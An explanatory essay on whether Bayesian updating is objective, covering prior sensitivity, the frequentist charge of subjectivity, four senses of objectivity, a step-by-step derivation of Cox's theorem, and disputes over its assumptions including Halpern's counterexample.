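# Is Bayesian updating objective when the prior matters? Cox's theorem, prior sensitivity and the charge of subjectivity

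## Bayes' theorem, priors and four meanings of "objective"

In Bayesian updating, a person gives a hypothesis a starting probability, observes data, and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate a revised probability. The theorem is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose work on it appeared in 1763, after his death. Pierre-Simon Laplace generalised it and applied it across the sciences. Methods that rely on long-run frequencies displaced it for much of the twentieth century, but it returned to wide use once computers made the calculations practical.

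The starting probability is the prior. Two people with different priors can apply the theorem correctly to the same data and reach different answers, so critics conclude that Bayesian results are a matter of opinion. Defenders answer that the rules of probability follow from requirements of consistency, and that people who reason without them fall into contradictions or sure losses. Part of the disagreement is about the word "objective", which the two sides have used to mean several different things.

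### Frequency and degree of belief

Mathematicians largely agree on the axioms of probability but less on what a probability measures. On the frequency interpretation, the probability of an event is the share of cases in which it occurs over a long run of repetitions. A fair coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads because about half of a great many tosses do. On the other main interpretation, a probability measures how strongly somebody believes something. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give the example of a horse winning a particular race. Because the race happens only once, they find it unnatural to read the probability as a frequency over imaginary reruns under similar conditions.

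Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and place it on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8. Credences are coherent when they obey the rules of probability, which require that none is negative and that the credences in a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its denial, who is incoherent because the two add up to 1.05.

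Which questions a statistician can answer with a probability depends on how they interpret probability. Frequentists interpret it as long-run frequency, so they treat an unknown quantity such as a drug's true effect as fixed and ordinarily give it no probability. Bayesians do assign probabilities to such quantities, which requires a starting probability, called the prior.

### The theorem in two forms

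For a hypothesis H and data D, Bayes' theorem reads:

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before taking the data into account. P(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. P(D) is the overall probability of the data, the sum of the likelihoods under H and all its rivals, each weighted by that hypothesis's prior. The result, P(H | D), is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data.

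With only two hypotheses in play, odds make the calculation shorter:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Odds of a:b correspond to a probability of a/(a + b), so odds of 1:99 are a probability of 0.01.

Bayes' theorem is undisputed mathematics, and it relates probabilities that one person holds at one time. Bayesians add a rule for updating those probabilities, called conditionalization. Under this rule, after learning E, a person's new credence in H should equal their old credence in H given E. The person sets the probability of every possibility that E rules out to zero and multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they add up to 1. The ratios among the remaining possibilities stay the same as in the prior.

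### One recovery, two conclusions

Suppose one in twenty patients with a disease recovers without treatment. A new drug either does nothing or raises the recovery rate to one in two. A doctor gives it to one patient, who recovers. The probability of that recovery is 0.5 if the drug works and 0.05 if it does nothing, so the likelihood ratio is 10.

Two colleagues hear the news. The optimist had thought the drug was as likely to work as not, so her prior odds were 1:1. Her posterior odds are 10:1, a probability of 10/11, or 0.91. The sceptic had given it a one in a hundred chance of working, so his prior odds were 1:99. His posterior odds are 10:99, a probability of 10/109, or 0.09. The ordinary form of the theorem gives the sceptic the same figure. The overall probability of a recovery is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0545, and his posterior probability is (0.01 × 0.5)/0.0545, or 0.09.

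Neither colleague has made a mistake, and they agree about the evidence, which multiplied each one's odds by 10. But her odds are still 99 times his, as they were before the recovery. A hospital that asked both whether to buy the drug would probably get opposite advice.

### The charge of subjectivity

Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, objected to putting a prior on an unknown quantity without knowing its distribution. In *Inverse Probability*, Fisher (1930) criticised Laplace's habit of treating possibilities as equally probable when there is no reason to think otherwise. He wrote that this doctrine "reduces all probability to a subjective judgment" and that a flat prior is "just as arbitrary as any other could be". He accepted the calculation as "a perfectly direct argument" if the population under study had itself been drawn at random from a larger collection of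 known make-up. In the drug example, he could have accepted the sceptic's 0.09 if the drug had come from a stock in which one in a hundred is known to work. He complained that scientists rarely have such a stock and supply the missing distribution themselves.

Later critics appealed to science's duty to the public. Sprenger (2017), in *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism*, quotes the statistician David Cox and the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who hold that probability as personal belief is unsuited to the "extraction and presentation of evidence of a public and objective kind". (This Cox is not Richard Cox, the physicist whose theorem is discussed below.) Sprenger also quotes the medical methodologist Lemuel Moyé, who fears that information with no basis in fact will "sneak in through the back door" of the prior. Mayo (2018), in *Objectivity and Auditing*, reports an example Cox gave her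 in conversation, in which a group of surgeons say they are 0.99 sure that an operation works and the analyst uses the figure "without inquiring where the 0.99 came from".

Not every Bayesian accepts the description. Gelman (2012), in *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics*, says that his inferences about a population are no more "personalistic" than those of physicists at CERN or of the US Census. This is a fair objection to the word, but it does not by itself show where a prior should come from when few background facts are available.

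The charge of subjectivity is strongest when data are few. Fisher illustrated this with a correlation of 0.99 calculated from four pairs of observations. Using his own method, which needed no prior, he put the chance that the true correlation was below 0.765 at 5 in 100. He pointed out that with a suitably chosen prior, the Bayesian answer could be 10 in 100.

Bayesians commonly reply that priors matter less as evidence accumulates. In the drug example, a second and a third recovery in a row would raise the sceptic's probability from 0.09 to 0.50 and then to 0.91. The merging-of-opinions theorems show, roughly, that if two people give probability zero to the same propositions, their posteriors will converge as their shared evidence grows without limit. Sprenger, who defends subjective Bayesianism, grants that these theorems do not answer the critics. They describe what happens with unlimited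 data and put no bound on how fast opinions converge, so they do not guarantee agreement after any particular finite dataset.

Mayo cites a result from the philosopher Henry Kyburg that starts with the evidence instead of the priors. For any body of evidence, there are two priors, neither of them 0 or 1, whose posteriors differ as widely as one likes. For example, after three recoveries, a colleague who began at odds of one to a million would still put the drug's chance of working at about 0.001. Mayo also quotes a different objection from Fisher, who wrote in 1934 that if the prior's influence disappears in the end, one may ask "what the expression is doing in our reasoning at all".

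Reporting only the likelihood ratio does not fully remove the difficulty either. The colleagues agree on 10 because the example states exactly what "the drug works" means. If it meant only that the recovery rate is above 5 per cent, the likelihood would be an average over all the possible rates, weighted by a prior for the rate, and the ratio would be what statisticians call a Bayes factor. Someone who spreads that prior evenly between 5 and 100 per cent gets an average of 0.525 and a Bayes factor of 10.5 from the single recovery. Someone who expects small gains and spreads it evenly between 5 and 15 per cent gets an average of 0.10 and a Bayes factor of 2. Sprenger makes the general point that differences in the shape of the prior carry over into the claim about evidence.

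### What "objective" can mean

Critics and defenders often misunderstand each other because a method can be objective in one sense but not in another. Four meanings of "objective" matter here.

*Repeatability* requires that the same inputs always give the same output. Sprenger calls a closely related idea procedural objectivity and notes its influence in the life sciences, where medical trials follow fixed protocols so that the result does not depend on who runs the analysis. Bayes' theorem is repeatable once someone has settled the prior and the likelihood. For example, prior odds of 1:99 and a likelihood ratio of 10 give a posterior probability of about 0.09, whoever does the calculation. Repeatability alone is a modest achievement, since a rule that always gives 0.5 is also repeatable. Richard Cox's theorem addresses the harder question of whether there is good reason to use Bayes' theorem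 and no other rule.

*Uniqueness* requires that the same information determine a single prior. If it held, the optimist and the sceptic could both be right to start from different priors only if they had different information. The worry about values and personal interests is largely about uniqueness, because they could not influence a prior that the information fully determined.

A third view treats objectivity as *convergence*, in which data bring people who initially disagree towards agreement. Sprenger quotes the statistician Adrian Smith, who suggested that talk of objectivity might be meaningful only when "a fairly sharp consensus of views emerges" from a wide spread of opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Charles Sanders Peirce in 1877. On this view, objectivity depends mainly on where an inquiry ends and little on the opinions people start with.

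*Calibration* means that the probabilities match frequencies in the world. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten of them happen. Fisher had something like this in mind when he called it a "perfectly objective fact" that a certain statistic exceeds a certain limit in 5 per cent of samples. Coherence does not guarantee calibration, because a person can hold beliefs that fit together perfectly and still be, in Mayo's phrase, "consistently wrong".

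A method can have one of these properties and lack another. A committee could guarantee a unique answer by imposing one prior on everybody, but the results could be badly calibrated. Two people who share a mistaken model of how the data arise may converge on a false answer. The following sections therefore test Bayesian updating against each of the four properties.

### The subjective and objective camps

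Bayesians disagree about whether there is a single right prior. Subjective Bayesians hold that coherence is the main demand on a prior, so reasonable people may start from different ones. Dennis Lindley, a leading subjective Bayesian, said that people often asked him how he knew he had the right prior. He replied that he did not know what "right" meant here: "The Bayesian theory is about coherence, not about right or wrong." Leonard Savage called personal probability "an excellent model for the concept of opinion". Lindley and Savage, whose remarks Mayo collects, accept much of what the critics say but deny that it is a fault. But subjective Bayesians do not hold that one prior is as good as another. Bruno de Finetti, the most radical of them, wrote that "objective probability never exists", yet Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, stresses that a subjective probability should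 still take full account of what the person knows and aim to describe the world well.

Objective Bayesians hold that a given state of information fixes one prior, or nearly so. The physicist Edwin Jaynes gave the best-known statement of this aim. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he asked that we assign the same prior probabilities in any two problems where we have the same prior information. He thought it "psychologically impossible to quarrel with" this demand. He accepted that a prior is subjective in the sense that it describes a state of knowledge and nobody can measure it in an experiment, but he held that it should be "independent of the personality of the user". On this point he sided with the frequentist critics against Savage, and wrote that personal probability "has no place in applied statistics". In his view, a competent engineer's judgement of a machine's reliability deserves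 weight because of the stress calculations and wear rates behind it, and the analysis should use those facts directly.

Jaynes's demand would require the optimist and the sceptic to hold the same prior if they knew the same things, but it does not determine which of them should change. That requires a further rule for turning information into a prior, and objective Bayesians have proposed several. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan (2010), in *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism*, doubt that the demand is clear. They argue that its supporters have not explained what "the same background information" is without assuming the point at issue. They also distinguish four varieties of objective Bayesian, some of whom do not insist on a single prior.

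The label "objective" also has rhetorical force. In 2006 James Berger, a leading objective Bayesian, defended the name partly by arguing that no other "will carry the same weight outside of statistics". Joseph Kadane, a subjective Bayesian, wrote that year that claiming objectivity is an attempt to coerce readers into agreeing without justifying one's assumptions to them.

Both camps do agree that credences must obey the laws of probability. One of the main arguments for this is a theorem that Richard Cox published in 1946.

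## How Cox derived the rules of probability

When probabilities are frequencies, their rules follow from arithmetic. If 30 of 100 patients smoke and 12 of those 30 have a cough, then 12 of the 100 both smoke and have a cough, so 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. A credence of 0.8 that a particular horse will win doesn't come from a count like this, so a frequentist can fairly ask why it should follow the same rules. Richard Cox, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed a few requirements for any system of reasoning about uncertain statements and derived the rules of probability from them. He published the argument in *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation* (1946) and developed it into a short book, *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961).

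### Two axioms

Cox wrote the book partly in reply to John Venn, a nineteenth-century logician who defined probability by frequency. Venn had listed ways people reach uncertain conclusions, such as trusting a witness or their own memory, weighing conflicting arguments, and working through a long deduction. He doubted that one set of laws covered them all. If none did, he thought it "vain to endeavour to force them into one science". Cox looked for features that Venn's examples shared with one another and with games of chance.

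Cox's first axiom was that, on given evidence, the probability of a statement determines the probability of its denial. He chose it because whatever makes a conclusion more probable makes its denial less probable. This holds when people weigh conflicting arguments, and also when frequentists reason from past events, since each occurrence of an event strengthens the case that it will happen next time and weakens the case that it will not.

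Cox's second axiom is that the probability of two statements both being true depends on the probability of one of them and the probability of the other, assuming the first is true. It applies to conclusions that depend on several things being true. The more entries a bank statement has, for instance, the greater the chance that its final balance is wrong, since one faulty addition is enough to spoil it. Cox's example is Sir John Maundeville's assertion that Noah's Ark could still be seen on top of Mount Ararat on a clear day. To rely on it, a reader must think it probable that Maundeville wrote from recollection and not from fancy, that his memory was sound if he did, and that he or his informants had truly seen the Ark if both of those are true.

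Neither axiom mentions repeated events or any particular scale of measurement. Cox compared the choice of scale to measuring a staircase. A builder can give its pitch as an angle or as the ratio of a step's height to its width, and the stairs are equally steep either way. Until someone has chosen a scale, "plausibility" is a more neutral word than "probability" for the numbers. The plausibility of A given information X is written (A | X), and (A | B, X) is its plausibility once B has joined that information. The two axioms then read:

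(not-A | X) = S[(A | X)]

(A and B | X) = F[(A | B, X), (B | X)]

Here S and F are unknown functions. Cox then works out what they can be if the numbers are to agree with ordinary logic.

### Van Horn's five requirements

Cox left some of his assumptions implicit. He required F to be smooth (twice differentiable), for example, but his proof also needs F to rise steadily, or fall steadily, as its inputs rise. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, drew on half a century of repairs by other writers and stated five requirements openly:

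- R1: The plausibility of a statement on given information is a single real number, and no plausibility is higher than that of a known truth.
- R2: Plausibilities agree with ordinary logic. Equivalent statements have equal plausibility, and a tautology (a statement that is true whatever the facts, such as "it will rain or it will not") has the highest value. Learning B and then C has the same effect as learning "B and C". Adding A to consistent information produces no contradiction unless the information had already ruled A out.
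- R3: The plausibility of a statement fixes the plausibility of its denial, and the denial never becomes more plausible when the statement does.
- R4: The system works for any subject. Some permitted plausibility lies between any two values on the scale, however close together. Any three permitted values can also occur together, as the plausibilities of one statement, of a second given the first, and of a third given both.
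- R5: The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. The function F that combines them is continuous, and it strictly increases with each of them, except where one of them represents impossibility.

R3 and R5 are more exact versions of Cox's two axioms. Van Horn defends R4 by arguing that people use the same rules of deductive logic in nearly every field, so a logic of uncertainty should be equally general. Critics dispute several of the requirements, especially R1 and R4, and Van Horn concedes that he cannot make a compelling case for every one.

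R5 uses more than the separate plausibilities of A and B because these do not determine how plausible it is that both are true. Jaynes illustrates this in a draft textbook chapter, *The Quantitative Rules* (1994). It is quite plausible that the next person you meet has blue eyes and quite plausible that the person has black hair, and it is reasonably plausible that both are true. It is also quite plausible that the person's left eye is blue and quite plausible that the right eye is brown, but it is extremely implausible that both are true. A rule that used only the separate plausibilities could not distinguish the two cases.

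Van Horn checks the alternatives. The plausibility of "A and B" could depend on any selection from four quantities: the plausibility of A, of B, of A given B, and of B given A. The fifteen possible selections reduce to nine when he counts selections that differ only by swapping A and B as one. Five of the nine lead to contradictions or absurd results. The other four all include the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B, and R5 is the simplest. Van Horn admits that he has "no completely compelling reason" to prefer R5 to the other three, but he knows of no controversy over it.

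### The product rule

Suppose that a reader wants the plausibility of three statements together, as with the three links in Maundeville's story. Let z be the plausibility of C, y the plausibility of B given C, and x the plausibility of A given both. The reader can combine B with C first, which gives F(y, z), and then bring in A, which gives F(x, F(y, z)). Alternatively, the reader can combine A with B on the assumption that C is true, which gives F(x, y), and then bring in C. "A and (B and C)" means the same as "(A and B) and C", so under R2 the two results must be equal:

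F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

By R4 the equation has to hold for any three permitted plausibilities, and because F is continuous it then holds for every value on the scale. The equation rules out many rules that look reasonable at first, such as averaging the plausibilities. If x, y and z are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, averaging y and z first gives 0.4, and averaging that with x gives 0.6. Averaging x and y first gives 0.6, and averaging that with z gives 0.5. The result therefore depends on the order of the calculation, whereas multiplication gives 0.128 in either order.

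Mathematicians call this the associativity equation, and Niels Henrik Abel studied it as early as 1826. Multiplication is not its only solution. János Aczél, however, proved that every continuous and strictly increasing solution is ordinary addition after a change of scale. That is, there is always a continuous, increasing function g for which

g(F(x, y)) = g(x) + g(y)

Raising the constant e to the power of each side turns the sum into a product. If w(x) stands for e raised to the power g(x), then w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y). Applying this to R5 gives the product rule:

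w(A and B | X) = w(A | B, X) × w(B | X)

Suppose someone combines plausibilities x and y by the formula xy / (1 + (1 − x)(1 − y)). Two plausibilities of 0.5 then combine into 0.2, where multiplication would give 0.25. But the formula satisfies the associativity equation, so some rescaling must turn it into multiplication. Here that rescaling is w(x) = x/(2 − x), which turns 0.5 into 1/3 and 0.2 into 1/9, and 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

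The product rule also fixes the values for certainty and impossibility. Adding a tautology to a statement doesn't change its plausibility, so multiplying by the value for certainty must change nothing, and that value must be 1. The value for impossibility must be 0. If it were 0.25, then by R4 there would be statements with values between 0.25 and its square root, 0.5. If one statement had a value of about 0.4, and a second also had a value of about 0.4 given the first, the two together would have a value of about 0.16, making them less plausible than something impossible. The same contradiction arises for any value above 0.

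### The sum rule

The remaining unknown is the function S, which takes the rescaled plausibility of a statement and gives that of its denial. Denying a statement twice restores it, so S(S(x)) = x. Many functions satisfy this condition, so the proof needs a second equation, which Van Horn obtains by calculating the plausibility of "B and not A" in two ways. If B has the value y and "A and B" has the value x, then by the product rule the value for A given B is x/y.

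The first way is direct. Multiplying the value for B by the value for "not A" given B gives y × S(x/y).

The second way starts from the statement that A and B are not both true, which has the value S(x). If B is false, A and B are certainly not both true. The product rule therefore gives "not B", on the assumption that they are not both true, the value S(y)/S(x). On the same assumption, B has the value S(S(y)/S(x)). Finally, "B, and A and B are not both true" is just another way of stating "B and not A". Its value is therefore S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)), and the two ways must agree:

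y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x))

This route is slightly shorter than Van Horn's but ends in the same equation. Few functions satisfy it. For example, S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x) does not, although it turns certainty into impossibility and returns the original number when applied twice, as a rule for denials should. Suppose B has the value 0.8 and A given B has the value 0.5, so "A and B" has the value 0.4. The two ways of calculating the value of "B and not A" should agree, but the first gives 0.267 and the second gives 0.252.

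Cox, who assumed that S is twice differentiable, found the general solution. For some positive number r, the value for a statement and the value for its denial add up to 1 after each has been raised to the power r. The requirements do not determine r, because the product rule holds just as well for the squares or the square roots of a set of numbers as for the numbers themselves. Cox set r to 1 as a matter of convenience. Van Horn reaches the same result by choosing the scale so that a statement exactly as plausible as its denial has the value 1/2. With that choice S(x) must be 1 − x, and the numbers can now be called probabilities. This is the sum rule:

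P(not-A | X) = 1 − P(A | X)

The probability of "A or B" needs no further axiom, because "A or B" is the denial of "neither A nor B". Applying the two rules repeatedly gives P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). When A and B cannot both be true, their probabilities add. The probabilities in a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities therefore add up to 1, as coherent credences must.

### Bayes' theorem in two lines

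"H and D" means the same as "D and H", so the product rule can start from either statement. For a hypothesis H, data D and background information X:

P(H | D, X) × P(D | X) = P(D | H, X) × P(H | X)

P(H | D, X) = P(H | X) × P(D | H, X) / P(D | X)

The second line is Bayes' theorem, with the background information written out. The derivation does not use frequencies. Part of the rule for updating is already in Van Horn's notation, where "D, X" means the information a person has after adding D to X. If plausibilities depend only on information, as he assumes, then someone who has learned D and nothing else should hold the probability on the left.

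### What "isomorphic" means

Under Cox's theorem, any system that meets the requirements is isomorphic to probability theory, meaning that the two have the same structure and differ only in how they label things. A continuous, strictly increasing function converts every plausibility in the system into a number that obeys the rules of probability. Because the function is strictly increasing, it never changes which of two statements is more plausible, and it can be reversed to recover the original numbers.

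Suppose a forecaster reports the square of each of her probabilities. She thinks B has a probability of 0.6 and A has a probability of 0.5 if B is true, so she reports 0.36 and 0.25. For "A and B" she multiplies these and reports 0.09. When she reports 0.25 for a statement, she also reports 0.25 for its denial. These reports can't be probabilities, because the probabilities of a statement and its denial should add up to 1, and here the reports add up to 0.5. But if we take square roots, her reports become 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the statement and its denial become 0.5 each, so she is following the rules of probability on another scale.

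Her scale also works for learning from evidence. The sceptic about the new drug began with a probability of 0.01 and, after one recovery, reached 0.09. If he reported squares, he would begin at 0.0001 and square both the likelihood, 0.5, and the overall probability of a recovery, 0.0545. Bayes' theorem would then give 0.0084, whose square root is 0.09.

So one odd pair of numbers does not prove that somebody is reasoning badly. A person who gives 0.75 to a proposition and 0.30 to its denial is incoherent if the numbers are meant as probabilities. But raising both to the power 1.09 gives 0.73 and 0.27, which add up to 1. Checking whether the same power works for all their other judgements would show whether the person is inconsistent or using another scale. For the person who averages plausibilities, no rescaling works, because the results depend on the order of the calculation.

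*Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) calls such a change of scale "regraduation". Jaynes compared it to the choice of a temperature scale. Physicists prefer the Kelvin scale because the laws of thermodynamics take their simplest form in it, and probability is likewise the scale on which the rules for combining plausibilities are simplest. Cox's theorem thus lets people choose the scale but not the content of the rules.

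### Jaynes and the extension of logic

Cox set out to show that one scheme covers every kind of uncertain inference. Jaynes used Cox's result to recast probability theory as an extension of deductive logic to statements that nobody can prove or disprove. In his 1957 report *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?*, he concluded that the rules of probability are the only rules for plausible reasoning that are both consistent and in line with common sense.

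Jaynes developed the idea by imagining a robot that reasons about uncertain statements. The robot must represent plausibility by real numbers, agree qualitatively with common sense, and be consistent, so that two valid ways of calculating a result give the same answer. He showed that ordinary logic is the limiting case in which the robot is certain. Suppose A implies B, as when an infection always produces a positive test. The product rule then gives B a probability of 1 once A is known, and A a probability of 0 once B is known to be false. These are the two standard forms of deductive argument from "if A, then B".

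Deductive logic cannot settle the reverse case, in which the test is positive and the question is whether the patient is infected. Here the product rule gives P(A | B) = P(A)/P(B). If one patient in ten has the infection and one in four tests positive, a positive result raises the probability of infection from 0.1 to 0.4. The less expected B was, the more it raises the probability of A. Jaynes used this to explain why a policeman who catches a man behaving very suspiciously is almost sure the man is guilty, because no policeman has seen an innocent person behave that way.

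Jaynes claimed that any rules that use real numbers and differ in content from the rules of probability must lead to an inconsistency or break one of his other requirements. He did not claim to have proved that the rules of probability are free of contradiction. Van Horn adds that ordinary probability theory, built on sets, meets all five of his own requirements, so those requirements do not contradict one another.

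Jaynes made a stronger claim to objectivity than Cox did. He held that a probability describes the state of knowledge of his robot, or of anyone else who has the same information and reasons by the same requirements. Two people with the same information could then disagree only if one of them had broken a requirement. This goes further than Cox's axioms, which the optimist and the sceptic about the drug both satisfy, so Jaynes had to add the demand that the same information lead to the same prior. Cox, by contrast, wrote that estimating a probability is usually "more like measuring smoke than counting children", since a trail of smoke has no exact length.

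Jaynes's reading has been influential. In *Probability Theory*, a review of Jaynes's posthumous textbook, Baierlein (2004) placed him in an "objective degree-of-belief" school. In *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, Van Horn (2017) continued the project with a new theorem. It replaces Cox's requirements with four others, each of which preserves some property of deductive logic, and it also yields particular numerical values for the probabilities. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) applies Cox's result to legal proof, arguing that a court's comparison of the plausibility of rival accounts can be expressed as posterior odds.

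Writers who use the theorem often leave out assumptions that its proof needs. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), a tutorial for engineers, presents probability as the only consistent extension of logic to degrees of belief, up to a constant exponent. It lists three assumptions: degrees of belief are real numbers, the system reduces to ordinary logic when everything is certain, and equivalent ways of reasoning give identical results. It omits R4 and the condition that F strictly increases, both of which Van Horn's proof requires.

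## Disputed assumptions in Cox's theorem and what it leaves open

Critics of Cox's theorem mostly accept the algebra that leads from Van Horn's five requirements to the rules of probability. They dispute the requirements, because anyone with good reason to reject one is free to reason by other rules. They focus on the requirements that each belief have a single number (R1), that F strictly increase (R5), and that the permitted plausibilities fill the scale (R4).

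### One number for each belief

Any two real numbers can be ranked, so R1 implies that any two statements can be ranked by plausibility. For example, a person must be able to say whether a certain horse's victory is more plausible than life near a distant star, less plausible, or equally plausible. Caticha (2009), in *Quantifying Rational Belief*, reports the philosopher John Norton's objections that some beliefs may not be comparable and that others may run in a circle, with A more plausible than B, B more plausible than C, and C more plausible than A.

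Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions uses two numbers, a degree of belief in a statement and a degree of belief in its denial, which need not add up to 1. Someone who knows nothing about life near the star Sirius can give 0 to "there is life" and 0 to "there is no life". Someone with proof that there is none gives them 0 and 1. Both people give 0 to "there is life" but different numbers to its denial, so no function S can determine the second number from the first. Belief functions therefore violate R3 as well as R1.

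Shafer argued that a single number cannot represent ignorance consistently. Suppose a person lists two possibilities for Sirius, life and no life, and treats them equally. Life then has a probability of 1/2. If the list is instead "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", equal treatment gives life a probability of 1/3, although the person has learned nothing about Sirius. Van Horn replies that the two lists express different information. Whoever writes the longer list already knows that life needs planets, because otherwise the list would include life without planets. This reply removes the contradiction, but it also shows that equal treatment gives no definite answer until somebody has chosen the list.

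Possibility theory, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed, also uses two numbers, a possibility and a necessity. A statement has high necessity only if its denial has low possibility. Under complete ignorance, both "there is life" and "there is no life" are fully possible and neither is at all necessary.

Van Horn defends R1 mainly on grounds of simplicity. Theories with two numbers are more complicated, and they lack the usual decision rule of choosing the action with the best probability-weighted average outcome. Arnborg and Sjödin (2015), in *What is the plausibility of probability?*, likewise observe that real systems handle uncertainty in order to make decisions, so they must eventually rank one event above another. This is a good practical reason for R1, but it does not show that the ranking existed before the decision, since a person forced to bet on Sirius will pick a side,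 perhaps by tossing a coin.

Caticha offers a bolder defence. He grants that a person's attitude to a statement is too complex for one number, but claims that a number can measure the intensity of rational belief. He calls this a tautology, since an intensity is by definition something that can only be greater or smaller. Shafer could accept that definition and still object that intensity leaves out how much evidence supports the belief. Van Horn himself names R1 and R3 as perhaps the most important area of disagreement. Dropping R1 need not mean abandoning probability. Arnborg and Sjödin conclude that where people can only partly rank their beliefs, several probability distributions used together can describe them.

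### Taking the smaller

A weaker version of R5 would require only that the plausibility of "A and B" never fall when that of B, or of A given B, rises. Setting the plausibility of "A and B" to the smaller of those two plausibilities satisfies this weaker version but not R5 itself.

Suppose B has a plausibility of 0.3 and A, given B, has 0.4. If "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, it gets 0.3. If new information then raises the plausibility of A given B to 0.9, "A and B" stays at 0.3, whereas multiplication would raise it from 0.12 to 0.27.

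Taking the smaller of two plausibilities also passes the grouping test that averaging fails, because the smallest of three numbers is the same in whatever order one compares them. But no change of scale turns this rule into multiplication. Combining 0.3 with 0.3 gives 0.3, so the rescaled value w would have to satisfy w × w = w, which only 0 and 1 do. Van Horn therefore calls strict increase essential to the theorem. Cox instead excluded the rule by requiring F to be twice differentiable, since taking the smaller produces a kink where the two plausibilities are equal. Caticha says that if the functions needed kinks, he would feel justified in abandoning the whole scheme.

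Van Horn reports that many people find strict increase intuitive and that others reject it. Coin tosses provide a strong argument for it. If heads on a fair coin has a plausibility of 0.5, a rule that gives a conjunction the smaller of its parts' plausibilities also gives 0.5 to ten heads in a row. Such a rule may still be useful for grading how possible things are, but it is a poor guide to betting. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) treats the matter as a choice between two theories. Its Cox-style axioms require only that F never decrease. Taking the smaller plausibility then leads to possibility theory, while multiplication, together with the addition of exclusive cases, leads to probability.

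### Halpern's counterexample

The proof fails without R4, even though R4 looks like a technicality. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, showed this with a small example in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999). His reasoner considers only twelve possibilities, in four groups of three, with the members of each group labelled a, b and c. Each possibility has a weight, and the plausibility of a statement is its share of the total weight of the possibilities still open. This is ordinary probability, except that Halpern shifts a tiny amount of weight from a to b in group 4 while all three members of that group are still open.

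| Group | Relative weights of a, b, c | a, given "a or b" | "a or b", given the group | a, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | just under 3/19 |

Each row fixes one value of F, the function that combines the plausibility of A given B with the plausibility of B. Group 1, for instance, fixes F(3/5, 5/11) at 3/11. F fails the grouping test on 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 because the result depends on which pair is combined first. Combining the last two gives 5/19 (group 2), and combining 3/5 with that gives just under 3/19 (group 4). Combining the first two gives 3/11 (group 1), and combining that with 11/19 gives exactly 3/19 (group 3).

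But this reasoner has not violated ordinary logic. The argument for the grouping equation takes three statements in a chain and finds the plausibility of their combination in two ways, which must agree. In Halpern's example, 3/5 and 5/11 occur together in a chain, and so do 5/11 and 11/19, but all three never occur in the same chain. Logic requires the equation to hold only for triples of plausibilities that actually occur, and with twelve possibilities there are finitely many of those. R4 assumes so many triples that the equation extends to every value by continuity.

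Halpern's reasoner meets Cox's other conditions. The plausibilities of a statement and its denial add up to 1, those of exclusive statements add, and Halpern proves that an infinitely differentiable F, strictly increasing above zero, fits every value. But no rescaling turns the system into probability theory. If the rescaled values multiplied as probabilities do, the product of those for 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 would have to be the rescaled value of both 3/19 and the number just under it. A rescaling must be strictly increasing, so it cannot give two numbers the same value.

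The counterexample is a bigger problem for the proof than for the practice of using probability. The shift in weight can be arbitrarily small, so the reasoner's numbers may differ only very slightly from ordinary probabilities. Halpern conjectures that every system meeting Cox's conditions is close to one that probability theory can represent, though he does not say how to measure closeness. He also says he is not trying to talk anyone out of using probability, which has many other justifications.

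### What Cox had assumed

Halpern originally wrote that Cox had overlooked the gap. Snow (1998), in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, answered an early version of the paper by pointing out that Cox had made the assumption he needed. Cox's 1946 article explicitly assumes that the grouping equation holds for all values. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, a follow-up published later in 1999, Halpern called his mistake a "glaring inaccuracy".

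He did not think the correction helped the theorem. Any sufficiently smooth F that satisfies the grouping equation everywhere is multiplication on another scale, whatever F represents, so assuming the equation everywhere means assuming most of the product rule. The second equation, for S, comes from calculating "B and not A" in two ways. Cox also needed it to hold for all values, including plausibilities that no statement in the problem has, and Halpern found it hard to see that as a natural requirement.

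Snow and Van Horn defend it by looking beyond a single problem. Van Horn wants a logic that serves every subject, and he also argues that even a handful of statements can have infinitely many plausibilities, because people's information varies. Suppose someone knows only that a point lies on the perimeter of a right triangle of a given height and width. The plausibility that it lies on the vertical side rises smoothly from near impossibility, for a low, wide triangle, towards one half for a tall, narrow one, whose sloping side is almost as long as its vertical side. The plausibility that the point lies elsewhere ranges from one half to near certainty. Snow similarly argues that people often base their degree of belief on a measured quantity, such as the half-life of an isotope, and nobody can say in advance what value the measurement will give.

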